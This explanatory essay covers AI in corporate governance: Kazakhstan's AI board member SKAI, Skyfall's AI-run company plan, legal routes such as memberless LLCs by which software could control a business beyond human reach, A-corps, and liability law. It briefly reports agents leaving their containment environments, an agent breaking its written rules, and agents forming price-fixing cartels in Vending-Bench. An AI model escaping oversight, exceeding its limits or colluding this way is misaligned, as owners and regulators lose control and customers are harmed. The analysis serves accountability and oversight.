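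Independent directors are supposed to have no ties to the company that could bias their judgement. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies in the fund's portfolio, and draws on the board's papers going back to 2008. A person with similar ties would probably not count as independent.

Kazakhstan's prime minister chaired SKAI's first board meeting in 2025. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, according to the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). The account does not mention SKAI disagreeing with anyone. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items".

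The other directors can easily outvote SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI, and the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gives the total as "eight people". If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, SKAI can change the result only when the seven people split four to three, and then only by creating a tie. The government is the fund's only shareholder and elects the board, so it could also remove SKAI.

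SKAI's vote may not be legal. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to be directors. The fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board, but Unicase points out that this law covers who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. Directors also cannot delegate their functions, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation in meetings and sign its ballots when the board votes in writing. Those people could influence its vote by choosing which documents to upload or how to word a question.

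A director can challenge an unlawfully adopted decision in court if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision, and so can a shareholder whose interests it harms. Unicase therefore advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. The country's financial regulator also considers the appointment unlawful, according to Birchall, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

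The government had promised that SKAI would make the fund more transparent and less subject to "human factors". On 11 November 2026, Kazakhstan's security service detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. President Tokayev later criticised the fund's corporate governance and its imitation of reform, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*. Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports the appointment of a successor. This is weak evidence about SKAI, because a detention is not a conviction and the alleged offence may have had nothing to do with matters before the board, but it does show that people still had the power to change the fund's management.

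### Skyfall's plan to buy a company

Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders previously sold an AI company to Microsoft, wants to give an AI much more power than SKAI has. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall had not bought a company when it announced the plan, so the announcement is not evidence of what its AI can do.

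Skyfall says its system predicts the effects of thousands of possible decisions before choosing one. Skyfall hopes to double the company's revenue within six months and promises to publish any failures. Revenue is a poor test because a shop can increase its revenue by selling goods for less than it paid, as Claudius sometimes did. Six months may also be too short for neglected customers to leave or for a careless contract to cause trouble.

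If the plan goes ahead as Skyfall described it, the AI would have real authority over most of the business without being a director. Skyfall would still own the company and could take that authority back. Whether Skyfall could then run the business itself would depend on how closely its staff had kept track of the AI's decisions.

### How human directors use AI

Birchall reports that directors mostly use AI to summarise board papers, follow market trends and tidy up minutes, often without a formal policy. Some rehearse difficult discussions with digital replicas of their colleagues. One chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions asks an AI to argue against every deal. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support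 its board.

These uses could strengthen a board, because directors who can use AI to query a 400-page pack of papers may challenge the managers who wrote it. A director who asks AI for arguments against a deal also gets an alternative to management's proposal, something the Israeli boards rarely had.

An AI summary of board papers leaves things out, and a director who reads nothing else can't tell what is missing. If all the directors use the same tool, they may miss the same problem. Without a policy, a board may not know who relied on AI, what output they received or whether the tool kept a copy of confidential papers.

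Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. An AI that settles a four-to-four split decides the matter even though it has no vote, so it has more real authority over that decision than SKAI would have over most items it votes on.

The same tools could also strengthen the chief executive against the board. One chief executive told Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, "I'd immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI," and added that he wanted to make his directors nervous. He was half joking, but a chief executive who chose the AI and the papers it was given would face less scrutiny from it than from human directors who could ask their own questions.

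In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their boards were actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards and has an interest in making the matter seem urgent, but its chief executive, Pippa Begg, called giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, knows of boards that have given AI a formal vote but says it is very uncommon.

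### GPT-4o against students and bank executives

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, describes an experiment that compared AI with people as chief executive of a simulated car company. The 344 human participants were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank. They played between February and July 2024, making decisions on matters such as products and prices over a series of simulated years. They aimed to maximize the company's value without being fired by a simulated board. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game.

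GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit and market share. But the simulated board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the best students. The model did well in stable conditions but badly in sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The bank's executives tended to make a similar mistake, while the best students kept more room to change course.

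Newer models might handle the shocks better. The game also left out much of a chief executive's work, such as persuading staff to stay or discovering that a report is false, and it supplied clearer figures than a café or boutique does. Still, the result suggests that a board should be careful about judging an AI by its performance in good years. After several profitable years, directors could trust the AI enough to stop checking its decisions, shortly before a shock that it handles badly.

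### What the law requires of directors

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. British law allows one company to sit on another's board but requires at least one human director. Delaware's rules on officers, such as the chief executive, do not expressly require them to be natural persons. But software is not a legal person, so it cannot sign an employment contract or owe the company duties that a court could enforce.

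Ordinary company law already bars autonomous AI systems from most boards. Romanova writes that no country has rules for autonomous AI in corporate governance and that existing systems operate in something close to a legal vacuum, but this is true only of rules written specially for such systems. The larger gap in the law concerns human directors who do whatever the software recommends.

Those directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not seen the sale agreement. A board that approved a merger because an AI recommended it, without examining the reasons, could face the same criticism.

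The decision alarmed directors, and Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies exempt them from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have adopted the exemption, which does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. A careless director may still face an embarrassing lawsuit but will seldom have to pay damages.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is neither an employee nor an expert in this sense. But if a finance director presents a forecast that an AI produced, the board can claim that it relied on the finance director. This gives directors a reason to have a person present the AI's work, even if that person has not checked it.

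The duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued the directors. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although ice cream was the company's only product. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead.

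A board that handed food safety to an AI and asked for no reports would therefore take a considerable legal risk. Regular reports would greatly reduce that risk, even if the same AI wrote them, because shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, not just a poor system. The law gives boards a strong reason to get reports on what AI does, but a weaker reason to make sure they understand them.

### Bayern's company with no human members

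The requirement for human directors applies to corporations. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might control another kind of American business, the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called members. It does not need a board, and a contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules. Bayern's route has three steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
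2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving the LLC without any members.

The LLC could still own property, make contracts and sue. If the program decided to rent a server, the LLC would be the tenant, and no person would have the right to cancel the lease or replace the program.

A company without members may not last. Many states base their LLC laws on a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this provision. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, examined the laws of New York and other states and concluded in 2018 that the plan would fail. A court might also doubt that an agreement between members still has any force once the company has no members.

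Bayern offered a second version that avoids leaving a company without members. A person sets up two LLCs, A and B, both under a program's control. The person makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, and neither has a human owner. Scherer accepted that software could effectively control an LLC in some way like this. No court is known to have ruled on either version.

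Practical obstacles remain even if the law permits this. American banks must identify their customers, and the federal tax authority requires a company applying for a tax number to name a responsible individual. An LLC could get around these rules by paying someone to act for it, but that person would know about the company and could report it.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern was right but found the result dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Authorities cannot imprison a program or offer it a shorter sentence for naming its accomplices. A registered company would also let the program trade without revealing that no person was in charge.

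LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to another state or country if the rules become stricter. States also compete for registrations, which bring in fees. A 2021 US law required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

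One objection is that hardly anyone would want to create such a company, because its founder would have to give up the profits. Criminals might not mind if the company served their cause in other ways, and fraudsters might do it to avoid tax. Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that someone could program an AI to work for them, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. Fagan's example is an automated service that prepares simple tax returns. If nobody could trace its owner, it might pay no tax and undercut its competitors, which would encourage others to hide their ownership too.

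Fagan would solve this with an old rule of property law that a thing without an owner belongs to whoever takes possession of it first. The first person to gain access to an untraceable AI and take custody of it could keep it, but would have to pay its taxes. If an AI were harmful or not worth owning, the government could offer a bounty for its capture. This would give people a reason to look for abandoned AI businesses, though it could also reward someone for breaking into a business whose owner had chosen to stay anonymous.

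However, a company can escape human control without an unusual legal structure. If an ordinary owner gives an agent the bank card and never looks at the accounts, the agent is just as free until something draws attention. The owner can still notice a problem and cancel the card, whereas Bayern's structure would remove the person who has the right to do so.

### A-corps

*How to Count AIs* (2026), by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes making AI-run companies legal, provided that people own them. The paper starts from the difficulty of finding out which AI did what. In its example, someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, some of which vanish when the job is done. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network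 has been using a defence contractor's connection, and each surviving system denies responsibility.

The article distinguishes two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a person who can answer for it. Thick identification picks out an AI agent or group of agents with stable goals, so that a court can penalise the one that did wrong.

An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is supposed to provide both. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, like any company, but AI agents would run it. It would work as follows:

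- The law would require identifiable human owners.
- The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate.
- Only actions carrying the certificate would count as the A-corp's. A contract without it would not bind the company.
- The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as the power to spend up to $500 on advertising.

The certificate leads back to the owners, which solves the thin problem. The solution to the thick problem depends on incentives. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore avoid giving power to agents with different goals, who might waste or steal the company's resources. A-corps whose managers chose badly would go bankrupt. Each surviving A-corp would pursue fairly consistent goals and would take care to obey the law because paying damages would leave it with less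 to spend.

This reasoning has a weakness that also affects human companies. An A-corp with $10,000 can lose no more than $10,000, even if it does $1 million of damage. Unless the law required insurance or made the owners pay the rest, people could assign risky work to A-corps with hardly any assets. DuPont's calculation would apply too, since an A-corp that expected to escape detection would gain by breaking the law.

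Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that critics may see A-corps as a route to gradual disempowerment, because giving AI agents a convenient way to hold property and sign contracts could speed up the replacement of people in business. The main answer in their case for A-corps is that AI agents already make large numbers of decisions that no person reviews, and will make many more with or without A-corps. The law could at least tie those decisions to an owner and to assets that a court can seize. The profits would also belong to people, which matters because Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose their income along with their work.

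That answer does more for accountability than for control. The article predicts that a surviving A-corp's goals will generally match those of its senior AI managers, and it does not rely on those goals matching the owner's. An owner who disagreed with the managers would have formal authority, but the managers would know the business and the owner might not. A-corps would be safer if owners had to keep a certificate of their own that could cancel any other, and had to show regularly that they could use it.

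### Who answers when an agent does harm

Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When Moffatt sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, calling it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

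At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly objected to language that treats AI agents as people. He said that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, that Ferguson wants to enforce existing consumer protection law before Congress passes anything new. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, partly over incidents in which agents left the environments meant to contain them.

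Ferguson also said that when AI companies claimed to have lost control of a system, records of its activity later showed that it had followed instructions. The PocketOS case only partly fits this pattern, because that agent apparently broke its written rules. But *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the agent never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa distinguishes between the developer, who sets the system's default behaviour, the company that gives it passwords and spending limits, and the user who makes the request. All three may have contributed to an accident, and saying "the company is responsible" does not identify which company.

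Ferguson's position is not law, and his record suggests he would apply it narrowly. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a supplier should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had misled customers about what its AI could do.

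Other laws fit agents less well. The main American law against hacking punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that it is poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts doubt that American law covers such agents.

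The same difficulty arises for agents that merely pursue profit. Several agents formed cartels in Vending-Bench. If one did so in a real market, its owner could truthfully say that nobody had told it to fix prices. Ferguson's comparison with a tool works best when the owner has told the agent to do the harmful act itself.

### Whether liability keeps people in control

Liability gives a company a reason to supervise its AI only if the company expects to pay more in damages without supervision than it would save. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm spends $2 million a year on reviewers who prevent $5 million of harm to customers. If customers would recover a quarter of their losses in court, dismissing the reviewers would save the firm $2 million and cost it $1.25 million in damages. If they would recover half, the damages would be $2.5 million, so keeping the reviewers would be cheaper.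 The ease of suing therefore matters as much as the rule about who is responsible.

The rule can also reward owners for staying ignorant. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and Ferguson's test for Rytr depended on what the supplier had reason to know. An owner who never checks an agent's records learns of fewer dangers and may claim to have had fewer chances to prevent them. DuPont's executives put off studying exposure to C8 for the same reason. Courts can discourage this by treating a failure to check the records as unreasonable, and legislators can require the company to prove that it supervised the system, as California has done for dismissals.

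It also matters who pays. If the company pays, the people who chose the system and set its limits have a reason to change them. If the law instead names an individual, the company may simply find someone to sign. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Knight Capital's chief executive had certified its trading controls, but they still failed.

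A law that requires human directors ensures that shareholders and courts have somebody to question, but a director can meet the requirement while knowing very little about the business. To preserve control, the director would also need enough information to recognise a bad decision, the practical means to stop it, and staff who could run the operation while the AI was off. Regulators could test for these by having a company switch off an important AI system for a day, as banks rehearse the failure of a data centre. A lawsuit after an accident can make a company pay for having lost these abilities, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.
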